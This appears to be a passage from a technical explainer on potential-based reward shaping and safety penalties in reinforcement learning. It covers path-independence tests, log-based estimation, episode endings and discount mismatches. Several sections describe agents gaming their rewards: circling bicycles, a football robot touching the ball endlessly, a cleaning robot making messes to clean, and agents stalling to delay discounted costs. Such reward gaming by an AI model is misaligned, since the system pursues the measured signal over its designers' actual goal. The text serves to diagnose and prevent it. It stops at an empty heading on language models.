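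This leads to a stronger converse, which requires the map to have what Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave call *distinguishing actions*. Wherever arrows lead from one state to two different states, there must be different actions that could take the agent to each. Under that condition, bounded potential-based terms are still the only ones that preserve the best policies for every reward and for all dynamics that fit the map. The condition rules out, for example, a state where the agent has only one action and chance picks the outcome. Giving those outcomes different penalties could not change what the agent does there.

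A floor plan therefore gives the designer no new kinds of harmless penalty. To use the additional freedom that Skalse and colleagues describe, the designer needs to know the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities.

### Comparing paths of equal length

A practical test has to use finite paths, because nobody can follow an endless one. *Calculus on MDPs* defines a cost as *finitely conservative* if its total is the same on any two paths with the same start, end and number of steps.

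The number of steps matters because of discounting. With γ = 0.9 and the robot's usual hazard levels, the potential-based penalty on the direct route is 4.5 for the first step and −4.1 for the second, so the discounted total is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4.1 = 0.81. The detour's three penalties are 1.8, −0.2 and −1.1, for a discounted total of 0.729. The totals differ because both equal γᵀΦ(Goal) − Φ(Home), with T = 2 for the direct route and T = 3 for the detour. Someone who compared them without accounting for the number of steps would wrongly conclude that the penalty depends on the path. If the robot waits at Home for one step before taking the direct route, both paths have three steps and both totals are 0.729.

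The shortest useful comparison is between two paths of two steps each. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave call such a pair a *diamond*. The agent goes from s₀ to s₂, through s₁ on one path and through s₁′ on the other. The difference between the discounted totals is the *curl*:

curl = [c(s₀, s₁) + γc(s₁, s₂)] − [c(s₀, s₁′) + γc(s₁′, s₂)]

If the cost is potential-based, both brackets equal γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), so the curl is zero. A single diamond with a nonzero curl therefore shows that a cost does not cancel. For the robot, the round trips from Home to the Ledge and from Home to the Corridor form a diamond. The level rule assigns 5 to one trip and 2 to the other, so its curl is 3.

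Zero curl on every diamond proves that a penalty cancels, provided the map has enough diamonds. If two one-way paths leave Home and rejoin only after three steps, there are no diamonds to check, so the penalty passes the test however large it is on one path. *Calculus on MDPs* therefore requires *diamond-completeness*, meaning that any two arrows out of the same state can be extended by one more step each to a common end point. Diamonds can then fill the space between any two endless paths, and their discounted curls add up to the difference between the two paths' total penalties. If every curl is zero, the totals are equal.

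The condition holds wherever the agent can reverse every move, because it can take either first step and then come back. The robot's map fails the condition because the robot cannot leave Goal. From the Ledge, it can move to Goal or to Home, but it cannot get from Home to Goal in one step.

The proof also needs γ to be below 1. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent moves around a ring of three places, never waiting, with a penalty of 1 for each clockwise move and −1 for each counterclockwise move. Every trip to a neighbor and back has a total penalty of 0, and no other pairs of two-step paths share a start and an end. Every curl is therefore zero, but a clockwise lap has a total penalty of 3.

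### Adding up costs around a loop

Without discounting, the natural test is whether the penalty sums to zero around every cycle of transitions, a rule given in Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024). Potential-based penalties pass because their terms telescope to zero around any cycle.

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero and the agent can get from any state to any other, the penalty c is the signed change in some function Φ. Let Φ be 0 at a reference state, and let Φ(s) be the total penalty along some path from there to s. Any two such paths have the same total, because each forms a loop with the same return path and both loops sum to zero. Extending a path to s by one step to s′ then gives Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + c(s, s′).

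The designer can also use this argument to avoid checking every loop. She follows one path to each place and adds up the penalties to get its provisional potential. She then checks that the penalty on each remaining arrow equals the potential at its end minus the potential at its start. Under the level rule, the robot's provisional potentials are 0 for Home, 5 for the Ledge, 2 for the Corridor, 4 for the Landing and 6 for Goal, reached through the Ledge. The penalty for stepping from the Ledge back to Home should then be −5, but it is 0. The penalty for stepping from the Landing to Goal should be 6 − 4 = 2, but it is 1. The designer would find the mismatch at Goal even if the robot could never turn back and there were no loops between different places to test.

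With discounting, a loop does not normally sum to zero. For n steps that start and end at s, the telescoping formula gives

total = (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

The total discounted penalty around a loop depends on where the loop starts. With γ = 0.9, the total for the round trip from Home to the Ledge and back is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. For the same loop starting at the Ledge, it is −5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.95, which equals (0.81 − 1) × 5.

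A tester can solve the formula for Φ(s), which gives −total/(1 − γⁿ). Loops of any length through s must give the same value. Waiting on the Ledge for one step has a cost of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and 0.5/0.1 = 5. The round trip gives 0.95/0.19, which is also 5. If all loops through each state give the same value for that state, and every transition lies on a loop, the cost is potential-based. To check a transition from s to s′ with cost c, the tester can extend it to a loop of n steps with a return path whose total is P. The loop's total is c + γP starting from s and P + γⁿ⁻¹c starting from s′. Substituting the formula for each total and eliminating P leaves c = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

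These tests assume that the hazard levels stay fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the classical guarantee is for a potential that does not change over time, whereas many current systems revise their guidance as they learn. Penalties can still cancel after a revision if the level used when the agent arrives somewhere is used again when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* derives this time-dependent form, γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). If the robot enters the Ledge at level 5 and the designer then raises the level to 8, the next step must still subtract 5. A program that looked up the new level would subtract 3 too much from the penalty, and the robot could gain reward by arriving before the level was raised and leaving afterward.

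### Costs that are never negative

Suppose a safety cost is never negative and satisfies the loop rule, meaning that without discounting it sums to zero around every loop. Then the cost is zero on every transition that lies on a loop, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is zero.

If the agent can reverse each of its moves, every transition lies on a loop, so a nonzero penalty can cancel only if it is negative on some transitions. The usual flag for unsafe steps is never negative, so it depends on the path.

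The exceptions involve moves that the agent cannot undo. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 5 whenever it breaks a vase, and nobody ever mends one. This penalty is never negative, but it is still the signed change in a potential, which is five times the number of broken vases. No loop includes a breakage, because the robot can never return to a state where that vase is whole. Every route that ends with one broken vase has a total penalty of 5. The robot still has a reason to be careful, because its runs can end with different numbers of broken vases. For the same reason, the penalty does not meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem.

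The peak rule is the same kind of exception. It penalizes the signed change in M, the highest hazard so far, which never decreases. This penalty is potential-based if the state includes M, but no potential defined on locations alone could produce it. A test for cancellation therefore has to use the same state description as the penalty.

With discounting, the corollary as stated is false. Let γ be 0.9 and set Φ to −10 everywhere. Each step then has a penalty of −9 + 10 = 1. This penalty is positive on every loop but still potential-based, because every endless run has a total discounted penalty of 10. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives the general rule that adding a constant k to every potential changes the penalty on each ordinary step by −k(1 − γ), and on a step into a final state, where the potential stays at zero, by −k. With k = −10, ending the run adds a penalty of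 10, the same as the total for continuing forever.

Ordinary safety penalties rule this out because the agent can wait somewhere safe without being penalized. If the robot can stay at Home forever with a total penalty of 0, and the discounted penalty is conservative, then every endless path from Home must also have a total penalty of 0. Since the penalty is never negative, it must be 0 for every step the robot can take on these paths, even one that breaks a vase.

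### Splitting a cost into two parts

Many penalties that fail these tests are only partly path-dependent. Suppose an agent can move only from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, with penalties of 4, −1 and 0 and no discounting. The penalties for a full lap total 3, or 1 per step. Subtracting 1 from each penalty leaves 3, −2 and −1, which sum to zero.

| Step | Cost | Circulating part | Cancelling part |
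|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B to C | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| C to A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Full lap | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The cancelling part is the signed change in a potential of 0 at A, 3 at B and 1 at C. The circulating part is a penalty of 1 on every step. Over ten laps the total penalty is 30, all from the circulating part, because the changes in potential sum to zero on each lap. The step from B to C has a penalty of −1, which is a gain for the agent, but the agent can't profit by repeating it because returning to B through A adds penalties of 0 and 4.

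Other potentials would leave different remainders, all of which sum to 3 over a lap, but the even split leaves the remainder with the smallest sum of squares. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that every reward function on a finite map, and so every step cost, splits into a gradient and a remainder that no potential can reduce further. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their step-by-step products sum to zero: 1 × 3 + 1 × (−2) + 1 × (−1) = 0. The squared costs, which total 16 + 1 + 0 = 17, therefore divide into 14 from the cancelling part and 3 from the circulating part.

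Without discounting, the remainder's flow into each place equals its flow out. With discounting, the outflow must equal γ times the inflow, so a loop's remainder is no longer the same on every step. Under the theorem, the designer can also weight some transitions more than others, and the split depends on those weights.

Mathematicians use the same split to rank things from pairwise comparisons. If team A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no list of ratings can account for all three results. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) fits the ratings whose differences come closest to the data and treats the remainder as the inconsistent, cyclic part. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) separates this remainder into inconsistency around small loops and inconsistency found only around longer ones. This distinction could be useful to a safety designer, because an agent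 exploring at random is much more likely to discover a three-step loop that raises its total reward than a thirty-step one.

### Estimating the split from a log

In a large problem the designer has no complete map, only a log of transitions with their costs. The same split then becomes a least-squares fit. For logged steps from sᵢ to sᵢ′ at cost cᵢ, find the Φ that minimizes

Σ (cᵢ − [γΦ(sᵢ′) − Φ(sᵢ)])²

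The fitted brackets estimate the part of the penalty that cancels, and the *residual*, what the fit leaves over, estimates the path-dependent part. With a few hundred states, the fit is an ordinary linear regression. When the states are images or sensor readings, a neural network can approximate Φ.

*Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) does this for a different quantity, the error in an agent's value estimates from one step to the next. It trains a potential network on stored transitions and uses the size of the residual to measure how badly the standard assumptions fit the data. Its decomposition theorem holds for any square-integrable function on transitions, so it also covers bounded step costs. However, the paper puts the discount on the current state, u(s′) − γu(s). When costs are discounted by a factor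 of γ per step, only γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) telescopes, so the discount should be moved to the next state when the method is applied to a safety cost.

The usefulness of a residual depends on which routes the agent has taken. If every logged run of the robot took the direct route, the undiscounted level costs are 5 and 1, and potentials of 0, 5 and 6 fit them exactly. The residual is zero, even though the level cost does not cancel. Adding one run along the detour makes an exact fit impossible, because the direct route to Goal costs 6 and the detour costs 5. If each of the five transitions is counted once, the fit spreads this difference of 1 evenly, at 0.2 per transition. The squared residuals then total 0.2, which is about 0.6% of the squared costs' total of 35.

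The robot's choice of route depends on that difference of 1, so a small residual is no evidence that a penalty is harmless. Adding two more transitions to the log, from the Ledge back to Home and from the Corridor back to Home, both at a cost of 0, raises the residual's share to about 42%, because no potential can make a step cost 5 in one direction and 0 in the other. An agent that has learned to go straight to its goal rarely turns back, so a log of its behavior would give these informative transitions little weight. The designer should collect some of the data from an agent that wanders, and should separately add up the costs along the routes and loops that matter most.

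A large residual can also come from noise in the measured costs, a neural network too small to represent the right potential, or a missing piece of the state, such as the highest hazard so far under the peak rule. Repeating the fit with more of the history in the state helps to separate the last case from real path-dependence.

### What a cancelling penalty changes

A penalty that passes every test still affects learning, and for one family of algorithms its effect is known exactly. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated values Q(s, a) and corrects an entry after each step:

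Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α sets the size of the correction. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives a potential-based reward with a learner that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make identical corrections throughout training.

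For a penalty, the equivalent starting estimates for an unpenalized robot are lower by wΦ(s). Suppose w = 1, α = 0.5 and there is no discounting. The penalized robot starts with all its estimates at zero. Its first step from Home to the Ledge brings −1 for the step and −5 for the penalty, so its estimate for that move becomes 0.5 × (−6) = −3. The unpenalized robot starts with an estimate of −5 for every action on the Ledge. When it makes the same move, it adds the −1 for the step to the −5 estimate for the Ledge, so its estimate for the move also becomes 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

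The proof is by induction. If the two tables have changed by the same amounts so far, the next correction is also the same, because it includes the terms γΦ(s′) and Φ(s) in both cases, through the reward in one and through the starting estimates in the other. The tables therefore always differ by an amount that depends only on the state and is the same for every action there. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. These include always taking the best action, and usually taking the best but occasionally trying one at random. Under such a rule, the two robots have the same probability of taking each action at every moment.

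For this kind of learner, penalizing the signed change in hazard amounts to starting with pessimistic value estimates for dangerous places, which experience then corrects. This may keep the robot off the Ledge for a while early in training, but it can also slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which learners whose initial estimates were too low could need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In environments without randomness, learners with optimistic initial estimates needed only polynomial time.

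Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning and extends it to related methods that learn value estimates step by step. For problems with discrete states, he advises setting the initial estimates directly and leaving the reward unchanged. When states are continuous, there is no table of estimates to fill in. He suggests that a potential-based term may still be useful there, because the designer can use any function of the state as the potential, even one that the agent's own representation could not express.

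## Setting the discount and the end of the episode

A penalty with the right formula can still fail to cancel when a program runs it. Real episodes end, programmers sometimes leave out the discount, and training logs often add up penalties differently from the agent. Any of these can make the penalty depend on the path again, or make the most dangerous behavior look like the safest.

### The hazard level of the last state

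Over a run of N steps, the discounted penalties γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), because each step subtracts the term that the previous step added. The agent can't change the starting term Φ(s₀), but its choices affect the end term γᴺΦ(s_N) by determining where and when the run ends. If the hazard level Φ is bounded, the end term shrinks to zero in an endless run, but it can be large in a short one.

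*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the end term changes the best choice. The potential is part of an added reward, so a high potential attracts the agent. From a state with potential 0, one action earns a reward of 0 and ends the run in a state with potential 1000. The other earns 100 and ends the run in a state with potential 10. The agent should take the second action, but the added term makes the two actions worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as it almost always is in practice.

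The remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where the run ends, so that every run from s₀ has the same total, −Φ(s₀). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last state to subtract its potential. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the whole added reward to zero on the final step. That fails because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the total depends on the state just before the end. A state where one run ends keeps its usual potential in any run that passes through it and continues.

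With discounting, the total penalty depends on the length of the run even if every ending has the same nonzero level, because that level is multiplied by γᴺ. The robot's discounted totals for the two routes therefore differ even though both end at Goal, and the penalty slightly favors arriving late.

Setting the final hazard level to zero also removes an effect that some designers want. Without discounting, the signed-change penalty kept the robot at Home at weights above 28, because Home has a lower hazard level than Goal. If reaching Goal and running out of time both count as endings with level zero, both penalty totals are 0, and the penalty doesn't keep the robot at Home at any weight. A designer who cares about the final condition should therefore add a separate penalty for it on the last step, one that is not meant to cancel.

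### A refund for falling

When the end potential is zero, the step into any ending refunds the whole current hazard level, even if the ending is a disaster. Suppose falling into a hole in the Corridor floor ends the run. At γ = 0.9, moving on to the Landing refunds 0.2, while falling into the hole refunds 2. The robot gains nothing overall, because the penalty has the same total on every run. But early in training, the robot is still learning from single steps, and the larger refund can mislead it.

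*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* measured this effect on a small grid where the agent had to find the one gap in a line of lava. Entering the lava ended the episode. In one version, the agent received a potential-based reward for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, the best step toward it earned a bonus of about 0.12, while a step into the lava earned about 0.5. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23% when the agent received only the task reward and 29% when the potential used the length of the shortest safe path. With a smaller field of view, the rates were 58%, 19% and 43% respectively.

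The experimenters also tried making the potential worse on squares next to the lava, but 56% of early episodes still ended in the lava. Under the formula, the agent loses the extra amount when it moves next to the lava and gets it back when it falls in, so the change could not deter the last step. If accidents during training matter, the designer needs a separate penalty for them.

### True endings and time limits

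A run can stop because the task is over or because the program has reached a time limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a standard software library for simulated environments, calls the first case *termination* and the second *truncation*. After termination there are no more rewards, so the value of what follows is zero. After truncation the agent could have carried on, so the learning algorithm should add its estimate of the last state's value. In the paper's example of a race, if the finish line terminates the run, a driver loses nothing by crossing it in a way that would lead to a crash just afterwards. If the line only truncates the run, the driver should act as if the race will go on.

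The potential must follow the same distinction. At a true ending it is zero. At a cutoff it keeps its usual level, and the value estimate removes the end term. To see this, let V(s) be the value of a state without the penalty. With the penalty it is V(s) + wΦ(s), as in the proof of the 1999 theorem. The penalties up to the cutoff and the estimate for what comes after it then add up to

−w[γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)] + γᴺ[V(s_N) + wΦ(s_N)] = γᴺV(s_N) + wΦ(s₀)

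A program that mixes the two treatments wrongly penalizes or rewards the robot for being somewhere dangerous when time runs out. If it keeps the usual hazard level but adds no estimate, the robot incurs an extra penalty of wγᴺΦ(s_N). If it sets the level to zero but still adds the estimate, the robot gains the same amount. Such mistakes are easy to make because older programs used a single "done" signal for both kinds of stop. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, in the library's documentation, says to leave out the estimate only after termination. The error is small when runs are long. In the lava experiments, which used γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the end term was at most 4% of the largest potential.

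Whether a time limit is a true ending depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) advise designers to treat it as one if the agent's job is to do well over a fixed period, and to include the remaining time in the state. If the limit is there only to make training more varied, the agent should learn as if the run continued. They trained a simulated one-legged robot both ways. The version that knew its remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The version that learned as if the run continued could hop for at least a million steps after training on episodes of only 200. If a robot will keep operating after training, treating the cutoff as a true ending gives it no reason to avoid a fall just after the cutoff.

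### Leaving out the discount

A programmer may write the penalty as a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the agent discounts its rewards. The plain difference is the correct penalty plus a remainder:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

Over an endless run the bracketed parts add up to −Φ(s₀), so the total discounted penalty is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The second part is a level charge multiplied by 1 − γ. Suppose the robot takes the direct route and then waits at Goal forever, with γ = 0.9. The plain differences are 5, −4 and then zeros, so the discounted total is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. The formula also gives 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 × (5 + 9) = 1.4. On the detour, the total is 2 − 0.81 = 1.19, so the penalty now depends on the route.

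When γ is below 1, the refund counts for less than the charge because it comes later. If the robot steps from Home onto the Ledge and returns after n steps, it loses 5 and gets back only 5γⁿ in discounted terms. To cancel the charge, the refund has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a refund ten steps later would have to be 5/0.9¹⁰, or about 14.3. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reviews Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method that uses this principle to make an arbitrary added reward cancel by the end of an episode.

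The remainder can be useful for safety. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching Goal and −1 for each step it takes to get there, discounted at 0.9, the direct route is worth 7.1 before penalties and the detour 5.39. With the plain difference, the robot takes the detour at weights between about 8.1 and 12.9 and stays at Home at higher weights. The correct penalty never changes its choice. But the strength of this accidental penalty on the hazard level depends on γ, which engineers usually set for other reasons. At γ = 0.99, it is only 1% of the hazard level per step. A designer who wants to penalize the hazard level should add a separate term for it and choose its weight.

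Some engineers deliberately leave the discount out of the shaping term. Jeon and colleagues found that including it made their humanoid's training unstable, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 in the learning algorithm. Training then converged faster and much more stably, though they acknowledge that the change technically gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. By the identity above, their robot received the correct potential-based reward plus 1% of the ordinary posture reward at every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses rewards written by a language model that don't enforce the discount either, and it doesn't claim that they preserve the best policy.

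The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) states that the shaping term must use the same discount as the agent. Suppose an engineer raises the agent's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 so that it plans further ahead, but forgets to change the penalty. The remainder is then (0.9 − 0.99)Φ(s′), which rewards the robot by 0.09 per unit of hazard at every step. If the robot enters the Ledge and stays there forever, its total discounted penalty is −0.09 × 5/(1 − 0.99) = −45. Staying at Home, where the hazard level is 0, gives it no such reward.

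### Why a log can show danger as a saving

Even when the discounts match, adding up the recorded penalties without discounting gives a misleading total. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for stepping from Home onto the Ledge is 4.5, and the penalty for each further step there is −0.5. If the robot enters the Ledge and stays for 19 more steps, the recorded penalties add up to 4.5 − 9.5 = −5. The table compares this with other ways to spend 20 steps before a time limit, with the robot waiting at Goal once it arrives.

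| Behavior | Total in the log | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the Ledge and stay | −5 | 0.61 |
| Direct route | −1.4 | 0.12 |
| Detour | −1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wait at Home | 0 | 0 |

Staying on the Ledge is the most dangerous behavior available, yet it has the lowest penalty in the log. The discounted total is still correct. After t steps, it equals the current hazard level times γ^t, minus the starting level. The same hazard level therefore counts for less with each step, and the credit of 0.5 reflects that decline. If the robot goes Home after the twentieth step, the refund of 5 counts as 0.61 and brings the total back to exactly 0.

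The credit doesn't give the robot a reason to stay, either. Staying on the Ledge forever would earn it 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5, the same as going Home at once.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives a general formula for the undiscounted sum of a shaping reward. For a penalty, the total in the log is

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_T)]

The last part is a level charge with the wrong sign, so every step of exposure raises the logged total. The experiments showed the same distortion on a version of the task with a wall instead of lava. In three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the smaller field of view, the agent went in circles and never learned the task. Its timed-out episodes in those runs had undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal, so ranking episodes by these totals would have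 placed the failures above the successes.

The experimenters suspected that the bonus for each step had caused the circling, so they turned it into a penalty by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end of an episode. Two of ten new runs still never learned, which means the bonus cannot be the whole explanation.

Safety researchers commonly train on one total and report another. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) notes that the programs it tests train their value estimates on discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted episode totals. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the two totals differ in size but neither can be negative, whereas a cancelling cost can give them opposite signs. The simplest safeguard is to log the hazard level, or to apply the agent's discount before adding up the penalties.

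### Stalling

Discounting creates another problem when penalties do not cancel, because the agent can make a penalty smaller by delaying it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 that comes 200 steps from now counts as 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.34. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. On this reading, the run has only a 13.4% chance of lasting another 200 steps, so the agent will probably never incur the penalty. If the run does last that long, the agent has underestimated the penalty.

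A limit on discounted cost can therefore permit the action it was meant to prevent. Suppose a job brings a reward of 20 and a safety cost of 10, and the budget is 1.34. Doing the job immediately exceeds the budget, but doing the same job after 200 steps does not. The delay reduces the discounted reward to about 2.7, which is still more than the agent would get for never doing the job. With a fixed penalty weight, the agent has the most reason to stall when stalling doesn't delay its reward. For example, a robot rewarded for every step of production could keep postponing a cleanup with a large penalty.

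*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the corresponding effect for rewards. If success at time T ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, the discounted return is γᵀ, so the agent prefers to succeed early. Setting γ to 1 removes this preference, as does giving the reward at the end of a fixed-length episode, where every success is discounted equally. Similarly, the agent can't gain by delaying a cost that falls only on the last step of a fixed-length episode. If it can incur the cost at other times, however, it can still gain by delaying it, and the designer has to count the cost without discounting.

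*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the discount and tightens the limit instead. The goal is to keep a robot's probability of entering an unsafe state between time 0 and T at or below δ. Without discounting, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ is enough. With discounting, the usual version of the limit can let the probability exceed δ, by an amount that shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1. The corrected version limits the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to δγᵀ, as if every unsafe step came last. For δ = 5%, T = 100 and γ = 0.99, the limit becomes about 1.8%. This restores the guarantee, but it is much stricter than necessary for a robot whose unsafe steps come early.

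A potential-based penalty with a zero end potential avoids stalling altogether, because its total is −Φ(s₀) however long the agent waits.

### Hazard levels that change during training

Designers may want to revise hazard levels as they learn more about the environment. The penalties still cancel if the program uses the same level for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the best policy then stays the same, even if the levels never stop changing, and demonstrated this with random potentials that changed throughout training.

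*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* adds that in an endless run the potential must stay within fixed bounds, so that the end term vanishes. In a run that ends, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did, and is usually set to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the zero final potential and the 2012 proof to keep improving its potential throughout training.

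The equivalence that Wiewiora found between a potential-based reward and a different set of starting estimates holds only if the levels stay fixed. Starting estimates cannot reflect later changes to the levels, so two agents that would have behaved identically under fixed levels can explore differently after a change. A single agent still learns an optimal policy under the standard conditions for convergence.

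Many algorithms also store past steps and learn from them again, which makes it easy to mix old levels with new ones. Suppose the stored steps include a trip from Home to the Ledge and back at γ = 0.9, and the designer later raises the Ledge's level from 5 to 8. If the program recalculates only the level of the state where each step ends, the step onto the Ledge adds a penalty of 7.2, but the step back still subtracts 5. The discounted total is 7.2 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.7 instead of 0. If the program recalculates the levels at both ends of each step, the total is 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0. The penalty then cancels at any given moment, but the agent's learning targets still change with every revision.

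Devlin and Kudenko's proof also requires that the level not depend on the action. Dynamic potential-based advice, a later method, learns a separate potential for each action in each state from an expert's advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method may not preserve the best policy even if all the potentials start at zero, contrary to the original claim. Once the potentials move away from zero, they shift the values of different actions by different amounts, so a different action can look best. A correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning in the paper's experiments. The paper proposed steering the agent's choices toward the advice directly and gradually reducing that influence to zero.

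*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead corrects the added reward at each step, using the agent's value estimates to keep the best actions tied and the others worse. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. The correction would be of little use for safety, because it would also stop a penalty from steering the agent away from a dangerous route that earns more reward.

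## Finding loops that pay: oscillation and repetition

When per-step rewards and penalties do not cancel, some loops may yield a net gain. An agent that finds such a loop can raise its return by repeating it, and a good enough optimizer will keep repeating it instead of finishing its task.

Klassen gives a small example without discounting. Four places in a row lead to a goal. Each step earns −1, except for the final step into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for each step forward along the row. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so every trip forward and back earns 1. An agent that repeats this trip forever, never reaching the goal, can eventually collect far more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the trip earns −2, as it did originally.

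Discounting can hide a loop like this. If the rewards around a loop of n steps have a discounted total of g, repeating the loop forever is worth g/(1 − γⁿ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the trip forward and back earns 2 − 0.99 = 1.01, so repeating it forever is worth about 51, while going straight to the goal is worth about 103. At γ = 0.999, repeating the trip is worth about 501 and going to the goal about 106. The loop becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.995. An agent that reaches the goal in tests at γ = 0.99 could therefore stop reaching it if an engineer raises γ to make it plan further ahead.

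### The bicycle and the football robot

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning reward on each lap while heading toward the goal and losing none while heading away.

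Parr tells the story with an extra reward for balancing instead. That would be a different problem, because the agent could earn this reward anywhere by staying upright. It might then ride in circles only because turning toward the goal risks a fall.

Parr's other example is a football robot that receives a reward for scoring and a smaller one for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Reducing the reward for getting the ball does not reliably help. If a goal earns 10 and a touch earns 0.1, a robot with enough time can match a goal with a hundred touches.

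Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle's problem on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, with no penalty for moves left or up. At their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever earns about 50 in added reward, while the roughly 40 moves to the goal earn about 33, plus whatever the goal itself is worth. The agent got worse at the task over 100 episodes as it learned to loop instead of heading for the goal, so its early results alone could have suggested that the added reward was harmless.

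A similar reward did much less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Harutyunyan and colleagues rewarded the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. Repeating a loop is not a bad strategy there, because the aim is to keep going for as long as possible. The reward still distorted the task slightly, since an agent would earn it constantly by letting the pole rock from side to side but would earn none by holding the pole perfectly upright.

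### Paying for cleanup

Suppose a designer rewards the robot for each reduction in hazard but doesn't penalize it for increases. The robot then gains 2 on every round trip from Home to the Corridor, because it is rewarded for coming back and not penalized for going out. A cleaning robot rewarded the same way would make messes in order to clean them up.

A loop through the Ledge earns even more. As before, the robot gets 10 for reaching Goal and −1 for each step, with a limit of 20 steps. Suppose it now also gets w for each unit by which the hazard falls. A round trip to the Ledge takes two steps and earns 5w, so it is worth making whenever w is above 0.4. The robot then does best to make nine round trips before going to Goal on the last two steps. At w = 1, these trips raise its return from 12 to 39. Above w = 10, it makes a tenth trip and never goes to Goal. The reward for reducing hazard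 was supposed to make the robot safer, but it favors the most dangerous loop on the map because the hazard falls the most there. In a problem with a budget, the same trips would lower the recorded cost if the designer entered each reduction as a negative cost.

The remedy is to make the penalty per unit of increase in the hazard at least as large as the reward per unit of decrease. If the reward is p per unit of decrease and the penalty is q per unit of increase, a loop on which the hazard rises by h in total yields a net reward of (p − q)h, because the hazard must also fall by h to return to its starting value. This net reward is never positive when q is at least p.

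The signed-change rule, where q equals p, is the borderline case. Refunding half of each charge also rules out profitable loops, but the penalty still depends on the route: 5 − 2 = 3 on the direct route and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 on the detour. Preventing farming therefore requires only that no loop have a positive total. This is a weaker condition than complete cancellation, for which the loop test requires every total to be zero.

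### Step scores for language models

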